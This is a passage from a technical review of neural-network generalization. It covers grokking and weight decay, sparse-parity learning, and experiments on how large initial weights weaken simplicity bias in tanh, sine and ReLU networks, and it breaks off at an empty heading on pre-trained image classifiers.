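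The theorem guarantees only that the late solution meets a necessary condition for having the smallest norm, not that it generalizes. In one experiment, 3 of 100,000 input features determined the label, and a simple linear network trained on 256 examples reached perfect test accuracy late in training. With a different target, the same kind of network reached perfect test accuracy early and then fell to nearly 50 percent. Lyu and colleagues call this drop "misgrokking".

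Their matrix example comes closest to a flat starting kernel. The model $UU^\top - VV^\top$, with $U$ and $V$ starting at $\alpha$ times the identity matrix, is trained to fill in a symmetric table from some of its entries. The initial tangent kernel is zero between any two entries that are not mirror images. Early in training, the model therefore copies each known entry to its mirror position and fills in zero everywhere else, much as a flat kernel on odd functions can use only their symmetry. Yet Lyu and colleagues prove that, with weight decay and a small random perturbation of the initial weights, training eventually recovers a low-rank table with small error. A table with $d$ rows needs at most on the order of $d\log^2 d$ known entries. On a 97-by-97 multiplication table with 5 percent of the entries known, the model fit the data in about 10 steps and generalized after about a million.

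So a model can learn to generalize even if its starting kernel carries no useful information. The preference for low rank comes from the way the model multiplies its weights, together with weight decay. We don't yet know whether a deep erf network has a similarly helpful preference.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) give a similar account in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. They expect late generalization when training starts in the lazy regime, the leading eigenfunctions of the initial tangent kernel match the target poorly, and the training set is neither too small nor too large. A flat kernel has no leading eigenfunctions, so it matches every target poorly.

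### Whether weight decay is necessary

Weight decay might produce the bias, or it might only speed up something gradient descent does anyway. Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97 without weight decay. The network eventually generalized perfectly, but the transition lasted from a training time of about $10^{100}$ to about $10^{10{,}000}$. They could reach such times only by raising the learning rate as the loss fell.

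Experiments with ordinary training times give mixed results. The small transformers in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) never generalized on modular arithmetic without weight decay or another regularizer. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), no runs generalized at a weight decay of 0.01 or less, all did between 0.1 and 1, and none did at 5. But *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports a 20 percent success rate with no weight decay for a very small model adding modulo 10, compared with 90 percent at a weight decay of 0.1.

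*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) traces some of the failures to floating-point errors that set the gradients of many examples to zero, so that generalization sometimes begins and then stops. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves, for a particular model, that late generalization can occur without weight decay, though in practice weight decay seems to be the main cause.

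According to *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), a network trained with weight decay never fits its labels perfectly, and the remaining error is proportionally larger in the parts of the target where the tangent kernel has small eigenvalues. This error keeps changing the features long after the network classifies every training example correctly.

### Learning sparse parities

A sparse parity is the product of $k$ unknown bits out of $n$. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on such targets, with $n$ up to 30 and $k$ from 2 to 4. For every combination of settings in their main experiments, at least a fifth of the runs at some learning rate succeeded within 100,000 steps. Some of these networks had only 10 hidden ReLU neurons and a few hundred weights. No fixed kernel with so few features can fit all 27,405 four-bit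 parities on 30 bits with weights of moderate size, so the networks must have learned features.

An example with seven input bits shows how this works. A single ReLU neuron starts with all its weights equal to one, the target is $x_1x_2$, and the training loss is minus the average product of target and output. Over all 128 inputs, the gradient is $-0.156$ for each of the weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $+0.031$ for each of the other five. One step of gradient descent raises the two relevant weights and lowers the others, even though the neuron's output is still almost useless as a prediction.

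These numbers come from the majority function, which returns the more common bit. The gradient for a relevant bit depends on one of majority's Fourier coefficients at degree $k-1$, and the gradient for an irrelevant bit depends on one at degree $k+1$. Barak and colleagues call the difference in size between these coefficients a Fourier gap. The gap exists because majority's coefficients shrink as the degree rises, which is itself a kind of simplicity bias. In a deep network with a flat spectrum, the coefficients at these two degrees would typically be about equal, so the first gradients might not distinguish relevant bits from irrelevant ones. Success from standard initial weights is therefore weak evidence about chaotic networks.

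Barak and colleagues note that a random network is exponentially unlikely to correlate with a given sparse parity. This does not contradict the prior-based account, because their main experiments used fresh examples at every step. With unlimited data, the labels rule out every other function whatever the prior, so the difficulty is in finding the parity. Their experiments with small fixed training sets are more relevant. In those experiments, networks trained with weight decay first memorized the examples and generalized later.

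### Whether feature learning itself helps

More feature learning does not reliably mean better generalization. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) compares trained networks with their initial tangent kernels on staircase functions, in which each higher-degree term builds on lower-degree ones. With more than about 1,000 examples, the networks had errors orders of magnitude lower than the kernels. But standard measures of how much the features had changed did not predict this advantage. Several gave similar values for networks trained on real and on shuffled labels. Multiplying the output by 100 removed the difference in how far the tangent kernel moved but hardly changed the generalization error.

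Louis and Mingard, two leading proponents of the prior-based account, co-wrote the paper, so they accept that a network can greatly outperform its initial kernel. This limits what one can conclude from a flat spectrum at initialization.

*Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (2026) argues that an intermediate amount of feature learning usually works best in practice. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds that feature learning makes predictions more accurate on average over training sets but more sensitive to the examples in any one set. On some targets, feature learning can still determine whether a network generalizes. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025), networks learned XOR with some inputs held out, and only the networks with small initial weights generalized to those inputs.

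### What the prior-based account can absorb

Mingard and colleagues allow for small effects from the optimizer and its settings, and the difference between 1.4 and 2.4 percent error on MNIST is well within that allowance.

The account can also explain part of the two-coefficient example. If the weights are Gaussian with a small standard deviation $\alpha$, the probability density of each coefficient falls roughly as $e^{-|\beta_i|/2\alpha^2}$. Sampling from the posterior would then also give solutions near $(1, 0)$.

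Weight decay is harder to classify. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) restates the standard result that a Gaussian prior on the weights is equivalent to a penalty on their squared size. A proponent can therefore argue that weight decay replaces the initial distribution with a narrower one, and that late generalization is slow convergence to the new posterior. This is a reasonable reply for tanh networks, since narrower weights bring back the simplicity bias. But it implies that the relevant prior is not the distribution of the initial weights, in which case a uniform prior at initialization no longer predicts failure.

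The reply does not work for ReLU networks without biases, because their prior does not depend on the weight variance. Weight decay can still help by favoring networks that fit the labels with a larger margin, but the account's posterior depends only on whether a function fits the labels, not on its margin.

The MNIST runs of Liu and colleagues are a more direct problem for the prior-based account. In these runs, ReLU networks with enlarged weights generalize worse than those with standard weights when they first reach zero training error, which is the point at which Mingard and colleagues record the learned function. The two priors over classifiers are nearly the same, so sampling from the posterior should give nearly the same error in both cases. The prior-based account needs another explanation for the difference, such as large initial outputs that lazy training leaves in place.

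The evidence against the account would be much stronger if a network with a uniform prior, trained without weight decay, generalized well as soon as it fit a small training set. If the network generalized only after a long period of weight decay, both sides could offer an explanation.

### Large weights without chaos

None of these experiments started from a network shown to be chaotic. The ReLU networks had large weights, which do not weaken their simplicity bias. The idea of a chaotic regime does not apply to the linear and matrix models. Doubling PyTorch's default weights in Omnigrok's tanh network gives a weight variance of about 1.3, which is close to the boundary between order and chaos, and two hidden layers are too few to flatten the spectrum at that variance. The LSTM may have been chaotic, since it has saturating activations and applies the same enlarged weights at every word, but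 Liu and colleagues did not test this.

The theorem of Lyu and colleagues has the same gap. It covers only homogeneous networks, which cannot lose their simplicity bias through larger weights, so it does not apply to the tanh and erf networks that can.

For a chaotic tanh network, the training-based account is therefore an extrapolation. It predicts that a lazily trained network will perform near chance on test data when it first fits the training data, and will generalize later if weight decay shrinks its weights enough. Shrinking $\sigma_w$ from 8 to 1 at a learning rate of 0.001 takes about 2,100 steps with a weight decay of 1 and about 210,000 with a decay of 0.01, according to the formula of Liu and colleagues. The real delay could be longer, because shrinking a tanh network's weights changes its function, so the network has to keep refitting the data. Without weight decay, the account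 gives no comparable estimate.

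## Generalization of chaotic networks on Boolean functions

In 2025, Mingard and colleagues in Ard Louis's group at Oxford ran the most direct test of what happens when a network starts training with a weaker simplicity bias. They trained tanh networks on seven-bit Boolean functions, varying the size of the initial weights. The networks with large initial weights generalized significantly worse on simple targets. This result is harder to interpret than it looks, because those networks kept some of their simplicity bias and most of the simple targets were simple in a rather special way.

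### The experiment

The main network has ten layers of 40 neurons, which is enough to compute any of the $2^{128}$ functions on seven bits. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that a network with $l$ hidden layers can compute every function on $n$ bits if each layer has $n + 2^{n-1}/l + 1$ neurons. For ten layers and seven bits, this is only 15 neurons per layer. Limited expressivity therefore does not explain why a network misses the target.

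The initial weights came from a Gaussian distribution with variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, where $N$ is the layer width and $\sigma_w$ ranged from 1 to 8. Each layer had 40 neurons, so the variance of each weight was between 0.025 and 1.6. In *Supplementary Information*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues place the border between order and chaos at $\sigma_w = 1$ for tanh networks without biases.

Mingard and colleagues ran the experiment 1,000 times for each target function. In each run, they trained a network with fresh random weights on 64 randomly chosen inputs, using batches of 16, cross-entropy loss and advSGD, a variant of stochastic gradient descent that Valle Pérez and colleagues had used in 2018. They measured generalization error on the other 64 inputs. Because training stopped as soon as the network got all 64 training labels right, the experiment cannot show whether chaotic networks would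 generalize with further training, as they might with weight decay.

To get targets of varying complexity, Mingard and colleagues took 128-bit strings with a chosen number of ones, usually no more than 64, and shuffled them a million times for each number. They sorted the results by Lempel-Ziv complexity and picked one function at each level, so each point on their error curve describes a single target. The error bars show variation across the 1,000 runs and don't measure how much the error varies among targets of equal complexity.

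### How gradually the prior changes

The prior over complexity changes gradually from nearly flat at $\sigma_w = 1$ to strongly tilted toward complex functions at $\sigma_w = 8$. Mingard and colleagues sampled $10^8$ random networks at each of several depths and weight sizes, and found that the distribution tilts further toward complex functions as either increases. In their replies in the article's *Peer Review File*, they write that the tilt becomes noticeable at about $\sigma_w = 1.5$ in ten-layer networks, and that they expect it to begin closer to 1 in deeper ones.

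The tilt also appears under two complexity measures other than Lempel-Ziv: how evenly a function's outputs divide between 0 and 1, and the length of the shortest logical formula of a standard form that expresses the function.

At $\sigma_w = 8$, hardly any simple seven-bit functions appear even in $10^8$ samples, so the prior at low complexity is an extrapolation. Mingard and colleagues checked the extrapolation on five-bit inputs, for which there are only about four billion functions. The five-bit sample includes the simplest functions, and the probability of each complexity level grows exponentially with complexity, as assumed in the extrapolation.

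### Errors on simple and complex targets

On the simpler targets, the networks that started at $\sigma_w = 8$ made significantly more errors than those that started at $\sigma_w = 1$. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both did poorly. Mingard and colleagues plot the errors but do not list their values. In a wider set of runs with different depths and weight sizes, generalization got worse as the networks moved further into the chaotic regime.

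The learned functions also differed in complexity. When networks started at $\sigma_w = 1$, the function they learned most often was typically simpler than the target, while networks that started at $\sigma_w = 8$ typically learned functions more complex than the target. The difference was clearest in a test with 100 training labels, which left only 28 outputs undetermined. In $10^4$ samples, no network that started at $\sigma_w = 8$ learned a function with a complexity below about 70, and no network that started at $\sigma_w = 1$ learned one with a complexity above that.

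In the same test, Mingard and colleagues took the unbiased learner, which chooses uniformly among the $2^{28}$ functions that fit the labels, and discarded every function above some maximum complexity. The learner's error was lowest when the maximum equalled the target's complexity, and it rose roughly linearly as the maximum increased. An unbiased learner can therefore generalize once the complex functions are removed, which supports the claim that the large number of complex functions is what harms a learner with too little bias. Limiting complexity made little difference to networks that started at $\sigma_w = 1$, since they rarely chose complex functions.

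The $\sigma_w = 8$ networks performed at chance in some tests but not in others. Mingard and colleagues report that in the tests with a complexity limit, the chaotic networks' errors from choosing among too many functions that fit the data can be as large as the unbiased learner's. But in another set of runs, increasing the training set from 32 to 64 and then 100 examples had a larger effect on networks with $\sigma_w = 4$ or 8 than on those with $\sigma_w = 1$. A network with a uniform prior would have gained nothing from the extra examples, so the chaotic networks must have kept a useful bias, as their prior suggests.

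### Targets that are nearly constant

Mingard and colleagues generated the targets by shuffling strings. Shuffling a string with many ones almost never produces a simple pattern, so nearly all the simple targets have very few ones. In several of the tests, the simplest target has a complexity of 31.5, which corresponds to an average of 4.5 Lempel-Ziv words. A shuffled string can be that simple only if it has about two or three ones among its 128 outputs. A network that always answered 0 would get about 2 percent of the inputs wrong on such a target.

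Even a slight preference for constant functions greatly reduces error on such a target. In a very wide and deep tanh network with $\sigma_w = 8$ and $\sigma_b = 0.8$, the outputs on any two inputs have a correlation of about 0.04. If all the training labels are 0, a network drawn from the posterior outputs 0 on about 80 percent of the unseen inputs. Its error is about 20 percent, compared with 50 percent for an unbiased learner, although it has learned nothing about where the ones are.

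So part of the gap between $\sigma_w = 1$ and $\sigma_w = 8$ may come from a weaker preference for the more common label rather than a reduced ability to find patterns. The size of the biases affects this preference, but the preprint gives $\sigma_b$ inconsistently, as a tenth of $\sigma_w$ in the description of the networks, a fifth beside some plots of the prior, and zero in the training procedure. Mingard and colleagues say they tried different values and found no substantial differences. If the biases grow in proportion to the weights, increasing the weights further would not produce a uniform prior, because the correlation would level off above zero.

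Some of the other targets provide better evidence because they have as many ones as zeros. Mingard and colleagues made them by repeating a short string. One target on five bits repeats 0011 eight times, so it copies the second-to-last input bit. Networks that started at $\sigma_w = 1$ could learn it from 16 of the 32 labels. Chaotic networks started at complex functions, and training never brought them to a simple one in $10^4$ samples, so they cannot have found the target. A constant function would be wrong on half the inputs, so a preference for constant functions cannot explain the difference.

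### A simple function with a low prior probability

Another five-bit target shows that Lempel-Ziv simplicity is not enough for good generalization. Its output string repeats 1001 eight times, so the function returns 1 when the last two input bits agree. This string compresses about as well as the string for the function that copies one input bit, but the function did not appear in $10^8$ random networks. Mingard and colleagues found that even networks with $\sigma_w = 1$ did not generalize very well on it.

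This result favors the prior-based account, because generalization followed the function's probability and not its compressed length. It also fits Yang and Salman's measure of complexity. Copying one bit is a parity function of degree 1, while checking whether two bits agree is one of degree 2, and networks learn the lower-degree function more easily. The account predicts a relation between error and prior probability, so the curves of error against Lempel-Ziv complexity only approximate it.

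Mingard and colleagues did observe good generalization with seven-bit inputs on the corresponding two-bit function, and even on the parity of all seven bits. They suggest this is partly because the training set was larger, with 100 of the 128 inputs.

### Predicting what training finds

The prior-based account claims more than that a weaker bias leads to worse generalization. It also implies that one can predict the result of training from the prior and the data. To test this, Mingard and colleagues estimated the probability that a network trained on $m$ examples ends at a function of complexity $K$:

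$$\langle P(K \mid S)\rangle_m \;\propto\; P(K)\,\big\langle (1-\epsilon)^m \big\rangle_5 .$$

The first factor is the prior over complexity. The second is the approximate probability that a function with error $\epsilon$ fits the training set, averaged over the five lowest-error functions of complexity $K$. Mingard and colleagues found those five by searching all functions that differ from the target in at most five outputs and sampling from the rest.

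Neither factor uses a trained network, yet the prediction reproduced the main trends in the complexity of the functions that 1,000 trained networks found. This held for both $\sigma_w = 1$ and $\sigma_w = 8$, for targets of different complexity and for training sets of different sizes. Using the single best function at each level, or the best 50, made little difference. The first version of the article compared the predicted and trained results only with histograms. After a reviewer asked twice for a statistical test, the authors added several, along with comparisons of means and standard deviations.

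Despite this success, the formula is crude. It treats all functions at a given level of complexity as if they fitted the data as well as the best five. At high complexity, most functions are unrelated to the target and almost never fit the training set, so the formula should give complex functions too much weight. Mingard and colleagues call the approximation crude in the preprint and justify it by its results. The formula also predicts the complexity of the learned function, not its generalization error, so a close match in complexity does not guarantee that the predicted errors are right.

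Mingard and colleagues also made a comparison that avoids this approximation. Training only the last layer of a very wide network on squared error gives nearly the same distribution of functions as the Gaussian process posterior. They did this with layers of 16,384 neurons and compared the results with those from a ten-layer network with 64 neurons per layer and all layers trained. The two distributions matched closely across three targets and three training set sizes. This is stronger evidence that ordinary training behaves roughly like sampling from the posterior, at least on these small problems.

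### ReLU networks and the choice of loss

Large initial weights could harm generalization for reasons unrelated to the prior. ReLU networks provide a control, because their prior barely changes with $\sigma_w$. If the prior explains the harm, ReLU networks should generalize about equally well at every $\sigma_w$.

According to the authors' replies in the *Peer Review File*, ReLU networks trained with cross-entropy loss still performed well as $\sigma_w$ increased, with modest changes in generalization. This makes it more likely that the loss of simplicity bias caused the larger decline in tanh networks.

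With squared error, however, ReLU networks also generalized worse at larger $\sigma_w$, which the change in the prior cannot explain. The authors point to the scale of the last layer's initial weights. Squared error requires outputs close to $-1$ or $+1$, so initial outputs much larger than that affect it more than they affect cross-entropy. Tanh networks with large last-layer weights also start with large outputs, so some of their decline under squared error probably has the same cause. The cross-entropy experiments are therefore a better test of whether the prior explains the decline.

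The squared-error runs used 128 neurons per layer because networks with 40 did not converge. Their results for $\sigma_w = 1$, 4 and 8 are a useful check on the general pattern, but the runs differ from the main experiment in loss, width and optimizer (Adam instead of advSGD).

Mingard and colleagues report broadly the same behavior with other optimizers, loss functions and activation functions, and with $\sigma_w$ far below 1. They could not make the simplicity bias much stronger than at $\sigma_w = 1$, so nearly all the variation in their experiments comes from weakening it.

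### Longer inputs

One reviewer objected that nobody uses ten-layer networks with 40 neurons per layer to learn functions of seven bits. The authors answered that the small system shows the effect and is easy to analyze, which is also why physicists study simplified models of magnets. That is a fair defense of a study about why networks generalize at all, but the number of input bits does affect how much bias a network needs.

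In response, they added an experiment with 128 input bits. An ordinary network generalized on simple targets, but networks with a slightly larger $\sigma_w$ did not generalize at all, and no network generalized on complex targets.

On longer inputs, a modest increase in the weights eliminated generalization. The counting argument plausibly explains this, because a learner with slightly too little simplicity bias needs labels for a fixed fraction of all possible inputs. On seven bits, 64 labels cover half of the inputs, but no training set could cover a noticeable fraction of the $3 \times 10^{38}$ inputs on 128 bits. The seven-bit experiments may therefore understate the harm from a weakened bias.

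### Images

Mingard and colleagues also trained tanh networks with 200 neurons per layer on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, again stopping when the networks first classified every training image correctly. The error on new images rose with both $\sigma_w$ and depth. When the researchers randomized 25 or 50 percent of the MNIST training labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank, as it had on Boolean functions.

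Lempel-Ziv complexity does not apply to functions on images, so Mingard and colleagues used the critical sample ratio, which Valle Pérez and colleagues had applied to photographs. It is the share of images with a nearby point that gets a different label. In random networks this share rose greatly with $\sigma_w$. But chaotic networks by definition pull nearby inputs apart, so the ratio would probably rise whether or not the functions became more complex in any other sense. Mingard and colleagues also could not calculate how well functions of each complexity fit the images, so they could not make a prediction like the one they made for Boolean functions. The image results show that the pattern is not limited to tiny problems, but they are weaker evidence about its cause than the Boolean results.

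### Boolean learning without gradient descent

The same group later studied Boolean functions with a different kind of network, a two-layer network with discrete weights, in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025). Each network corresponds to exactly one formula in disjunctive normal form, which joins AND expressions with OR. This lets researchers read a network's features as parts of a formula and follow how they change during learning.

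The networks learn by a Monte Carlo method, which relies on random changes instead of gradients. Mingard and colleagues found that learning followed a predictable course and produced interpretable features. They attribute generalization to both the initial bias and these features. This gives feature learning a larger role than in the experiments on chaotic networks, where the authors mostly treated it as secondary. Their work does not replicate those experiments, because both the networks and the learning method are different.

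Louis's group did all of this work, from the main seven-bit experiment to the discrete networks. The code for the chaotic networks is public, and the networks are small enough that another group could repeat the main experiment with little compute. The most useful change to the experiment would be to use balanced targets throughout, so that a preference for constant functions gives no advantage.

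## Generalization of networks with large initial weights on images and signals

Researchers outside Louis's group have seen even larger effects on images. Some networks with large initial weights fit every training image but do no better than chance on new ones, as the prior-based account predicts for a uniform prior. However, none of these researchers sampled the prior, and large weights can also change how a network trains. Their results are evidence about the prior only where the change in initialization also changed the prior.

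### Why deep chaotic networks memorize

*Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz, 2019) analyzes lazy training in very wide, very deep networks. In this regime, the neural tangent kernel $\Theta$ determines the outcome, and two quantities summarize it.

The first is the condition number, the ratio of the kernel's largest eigenvalue on the training inputs to its smallest. Gradient descent fits each part of the labels at a rate proportional to the matching eigenvalue, and it diverges if the learning rate exceeds about two divided by the largest eigenvalue. Fitting the slowest part therefore takes a number of steps roughly proportional to the condition number.

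The second quantity is the mean prediction, which is the trained network's output on a new input, averaged over random initial weights. Its formula is the same as for training the last layer, with $\Theta$ in place of the conjugate kernel.

Both quantities depend on how the kernel changes from one layer to the next:

$$\Theta^{l+1}(x,x') = \Sigma^{l+1}(x,x') + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(u)\phi'(u')\big]\,\Theta^{l}(x,x') .$$

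When $x = x'$, the factor multiplying $\Theta^l$ is $\chi_1$, which is above 1 in the chaotic regime, so the kernel's diagonal entries grow exponentially with depth. For two distinct inputs, the factor approaches $\chi_{c^*}$, the slope of the correlation map at $c^*$. This slope is below 1, so the off-diagonal entries stay bounded. Relative to its diagonal, the kernel approaches the identity matrix, so a training step on one input has almost no effect on the output for any other.

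The table shows how both quantities change with depth $l$ for erf and tanh networks, with $m$ training examples and labels that average zero.

| | Ordered | Boundary | Chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition number, tangent kernel | grows exponentially | approaches $(m+2)/2$ | approaches 1 |
| Condition number, conjugate kernel | grows exponentially | grows at least linearly | approaches $1 + mc^*/(1-c^*)$ |
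| Mean prediction, tangent kernel | approaches a limit that depends on the data | shrinks like $1/l$ | shrinks like $l(\chi_{c^*}/\chi_1)^l$ |
| Mean prediction, conjugate kernel | approaches a limit that depends on the data | shrinks like $1/l$ | shrinks like $\chi_{c^*}^l$ |

A deep ordered network takes exponentially long to fit its labels, but what it learns carries over to new inputs. A deep chaotic network fits all parts of its labels equally fast but learns almost nothing about new inputs. A small mean prediction could still indicate the right class, but a single network also keeps the random output it had on each new input before training. This output does not shrink with depth, so it outweighs the mean prediction.

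In the chaotic regime, the tangent kernel also flattens faster than the conjugate kernel. For the erf network with weight variance 4 and no biases, the mean prediction under the tangent kernel shrinks by a factor of $e$ about every 1.7 layers, ignoring the slowly growing factor $l$. Correlations in the conjugate kernel take about six layers to shrink by the same factor.

The two kernels can lead to different conclusions about whether any simplicity bias remains. With bias terms in every layer, the conjugate kernel's correlations converge to a positive $c^*$, and the prior can very strongly favor constant functions. The tangent kernel still approaches the identity, because its diagonal grows without limit. Lazy training of such a network would therefore memorize the data, even though functions sampled from the prior would often be constant. So memorization by a deep chaotic network is weak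 evidence that its prior is uniform.

### Chance accuracy on CIFAR-10

Xiao and colleagues tested the theory on finite-width convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. They used 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10 and 400 combinations of weight variance and depth. Deep in the chaotic regime, every network reached perfect training accuracy, but test accuracy was about 10 percent, which is chance for ten classes. In the ordered regime, deep networks failed to fit the training images. The depths at which training or generalization broke down matched the theory's predictions.

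The successful training of chaotic networks seems to contradict Schoenholz and colleagues' earlier finding that networks much deeper than $\xi_c$ do not train. The learning rate probably explains much of the difference. The largest eigenvalue grows like $\chi_1^l$ in the chaotic regime, so the learning rate has to shrink just as fast. In the 32-layer erf network, it would have to be more than a million times smaller than in a one-layer network. Xiao and colleagues set the learning rate to a tenth of the theoretical maximum for each network.

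They also calculated the test accuracy of infinitely wide networks over a similar grid, with and without average pooling, which averages over all positions in the image before the last layer. Pooling multiplies the mean prediction in the chaotic regime by the number of positions $d$, but the prediction decays exponentially with depth, which soon cancels the gain. With 36 positions and the erf settings above, pooling would delay the loss of generalization by only about six layers.

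These experiments confirm that large weights and depth together can reduce a network to pure memorization on real images. Both accounts of generalization predict memorization when training is lazy and the kernel is flat, so the experiments do not favor either one. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not directly apply to narrower networks or large learning rates. They calculated the conjugate kernel, which fixes the prior at infinite width, but did not estimate the probability of any function.

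### Sine networks that memorize without depth

In *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020) reached chance accuracy with a network that had a single hidden layer of 1,024 sine neurons and no biases. They drew the first layer's weights from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and kept the usual initialization for the second layer. They trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), using plain stochastic gradient descent without weight decay.

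As $\sigma$ grew, test accuracy fell from ordinary levels to chance while training accuracy stayed perfect. Mehta and colleagues call this "extreme memorization". It occurred on all three datasets and in four-layer networks.

As with Boolean inputs, one layer of sine neurons with large weights is enough to make the outputs on different inputs nearly uncorrelated. For a neuron with random weights $w$, Mehta and colleagues bound the average product of its outputs on two images:

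$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sin(w\cdot x)\sin(w\cdot x')\big]\Big| \le e^{-\sigma^2\|x-x'\|^2/2} .$$

Suppose two images differ by 0.1 in each of their 3,072 pixel values. At $\sigma = 0.01$, the bound is 0.998, which rules out almost nothing. At $\sigma = 1$, it is about $2 \times 10^{-7}$, so the hidden layer represents these very similar images as unrelated.

The bound is wrong for exactly opposite inputs but holds when pixel values are never negative, so the mistake matters little for images.

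The collapse in test accuracy at large $\sigma$ does not depend on a badly chosen learning rate. With large first-layer weights, the gradients are small compared with the weights, so the first layer barely moves. Mehta and colleagues varied the first layer's learning rate over a wide range at $\sigma = 1$, and the network still memorized until the rate became so high that it stopped fitting the training set. When they froze the first layer entirely, the network no longer fit every training image, but test accuracy still collapsed at large $\sigma$.

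They did not measure the prior of the sine networks, but it is fairly safe to infer from the bound that a wide random network assigns nearly independent labels to the images if its hidden layer gives nearly uncorrelated outputs on all of them. Of the experiments on images, this one comes closest to training from a uniform prior.

### ReLU networks and the loss function

ReLU networks also generalized worse as $\sigma$ grew, but their test accuracy leveled off above chance. The prior cannot explain this decline, because larger weights only scale up the outputs of a ReLU network without biases.

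Mehta and colleagues attribute the decline in test accuracy to the loss function, which depends on the size of the outputs. They tried three losses on all three datasets, and accuracy fell with each.

- With softmax cross-entropy, the gradient for each output is the predicted probability of the class minus its correct value. When the outputs are tiny, every class has the same probability, so all images of a class give the same gradient. When the outputs are huge, the network is almost certain of whichever class it happens to favor, so images of the same class give different gradients.
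- Hinge loss asks the correct class's output to exceed the others by a fixed margin. Multiplying the outputs by $\alpha$ has the same effect as dividing the margin by $\alpha$. With almost no margin, each wrong class contributes to the gradient for only about half the images, more or less at random.
- With squared loss, the gradient is the output minus the label, so large random outputs drown out the label. Training diverged if the weights were much too large, so here Mehta and colleagues increased $\sigma$ by factors of two instead of ten.

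In each case the gradients for images of the same class agree less, so a step that helps one image helps the others less. Mehta and colleagues measure this agreement by dividing the average inner product of two examples' gradients by the square of the average gradient length. This alignment measure followed test accuracy as they varied $\sigma$. A version that compares hidden-layer outputs instead of gradients also rose when they switched to convolutional networks and fell when they shuffled the labels.

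The measure is closely related to the tangent kernel. For a network with one output, the inner product of two examples' gradients is the tangent kernel between them, multiplied by the derivative of the loss at each example. Low gradient alignment in the sine networks is thus the same effect that Xiao and colleagues derived for deep erf and tanh networks.

Mehta and colleagues argue that rescaling the loss, for example by dividing the outputs by $\alpha$ before the softmax, could undo the harm to ReLU networks. The network would still train differently, even with the original loss restored. The first layer's gradient would be $\alpha$ times smaller and its weights $\alpha$ times larger, so each step would change the weights $\alpha^2$ times less relative to their size. Weaker feature learning may therefore account for part of the decline that they attribute to the loss.

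In the Boolean experiments, larger weights caused only modest changes in the ReLU control under cross-entropy, but Mehta and colleagues increased the weights by much larger factors. At such scales, even networks whose prior does not change can generalize noticeably worse.

### High frequencies that survive training

In *How much does Initialization Affect Generalization?*, Ramasinghe, Macdonald and colleagues (2023) describe functions by their frequencies instead of their degree. They argue that gradient descent hardly changes very high frequencies, so any present at initialization remain after training.

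Their theorem covers any model whose output is differentiable in its weights. They restrict the network's function to a bounded region $D$ that contains the data and write $\hat h(\xi)$ for its Fourier transform at frequency $\xi$. Under gradient descent with very small steps on $m$ examples,

$$\frac{d\hat h(\xi)}{dt} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} r_j \int_D e^{-\mathrm{i}\,\xi\cdot x}\,\Theta_t(x,x_j)\,dx ,$$

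where $r_j$ is the derivative of the loss at example $j$ and $\Theta_t$ is the tangent kernel at time $t$. Each integral is the Fourier transform of an integrable function, and by the Riemann–Lebesgue lemma such a transform goes to zero at high frequencies. So for any speed, however low, there is a frequency above which the function changes more slowly than that.

The theorem is so general that it establishes little about any particular network. It does not give the frequency at which the slowdown begins. In a chaotic network, the tangent kernel is sharply peaked around each training input, so it contains high frequencies and the slowdown may begin only at very high frequencies. The same lemma implies that the initial function has little content at sufficiently high frequencies. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a harmful amount of the initial function's high-frequency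 content survives training.

Ramasinghe and colleagues first fitted eight points from a sum of two slow sine waves, using networks with 256 neurons per layer. ReLU networks of every depth produced a smooth curve through the points. Networks with sine or Gaussian (bell-shaped) activations produced more erratic curves as they got deeper. The measured spectra of the untrained networks also contained more high frequencies with each added layer.

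In the next experiment, the target was $\sin(\pi x)$, sampled once per unit of $x$. The outcome depended on how they prepared the network.

| Network | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Standard random weights, low frequencies only | Smooth curve |
| ReLU | Pre-trained on $\sin(10\pi x)$ | Fits the points, keeps the fast oscillation |
| Gaussian | Standard random weights, some high frequencies | Erratic curve |
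| Gaussian | Smaller random weights, low frequencies only | Smooth curve |

The pre-trained ReLU network shows how a starting function can persist through training. At points one unit apart, $\sin(10\pi x)$ always has the same value, so the training data contain almost no information about the oscillation. The network fits the points by adding a slow wave, and little in the data pushes it to remove the fast one.

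Only the two Gaussian networks differ in the size of their random weights, so they are the relevant comparison for the effect of weight variance. Ramasinghe and colleagues measured the spectrum of the networks at initialization, which is direct evidence about the functions such weights produce, but measuring the prior would require sampling many networks. They also judged generalization by the smoothness of the curve, which assumes that the right answer is simple.

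A further experiment shows that a simple starting function is not enough for good generalization. Ramasinghe and colleagues pre-trained a Gaussian network to output a constant, which removed the high frequencies, but the result was still erratic after they trained it on the sparse points. High frequencies trained almost as fast as low ones in this network, so training added new high frequencies. This suggests that the tangent kernel matters as well as the starting function.

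The same may not hold outside curve fitting. *Frequency and Generalisation of Periodic Activation Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that networks with periodic activations ended training at similar frequencies whether they started with low or high ones, and that their weights generally grew to similar sizes.

### Image classifiers pre-trained on random labels

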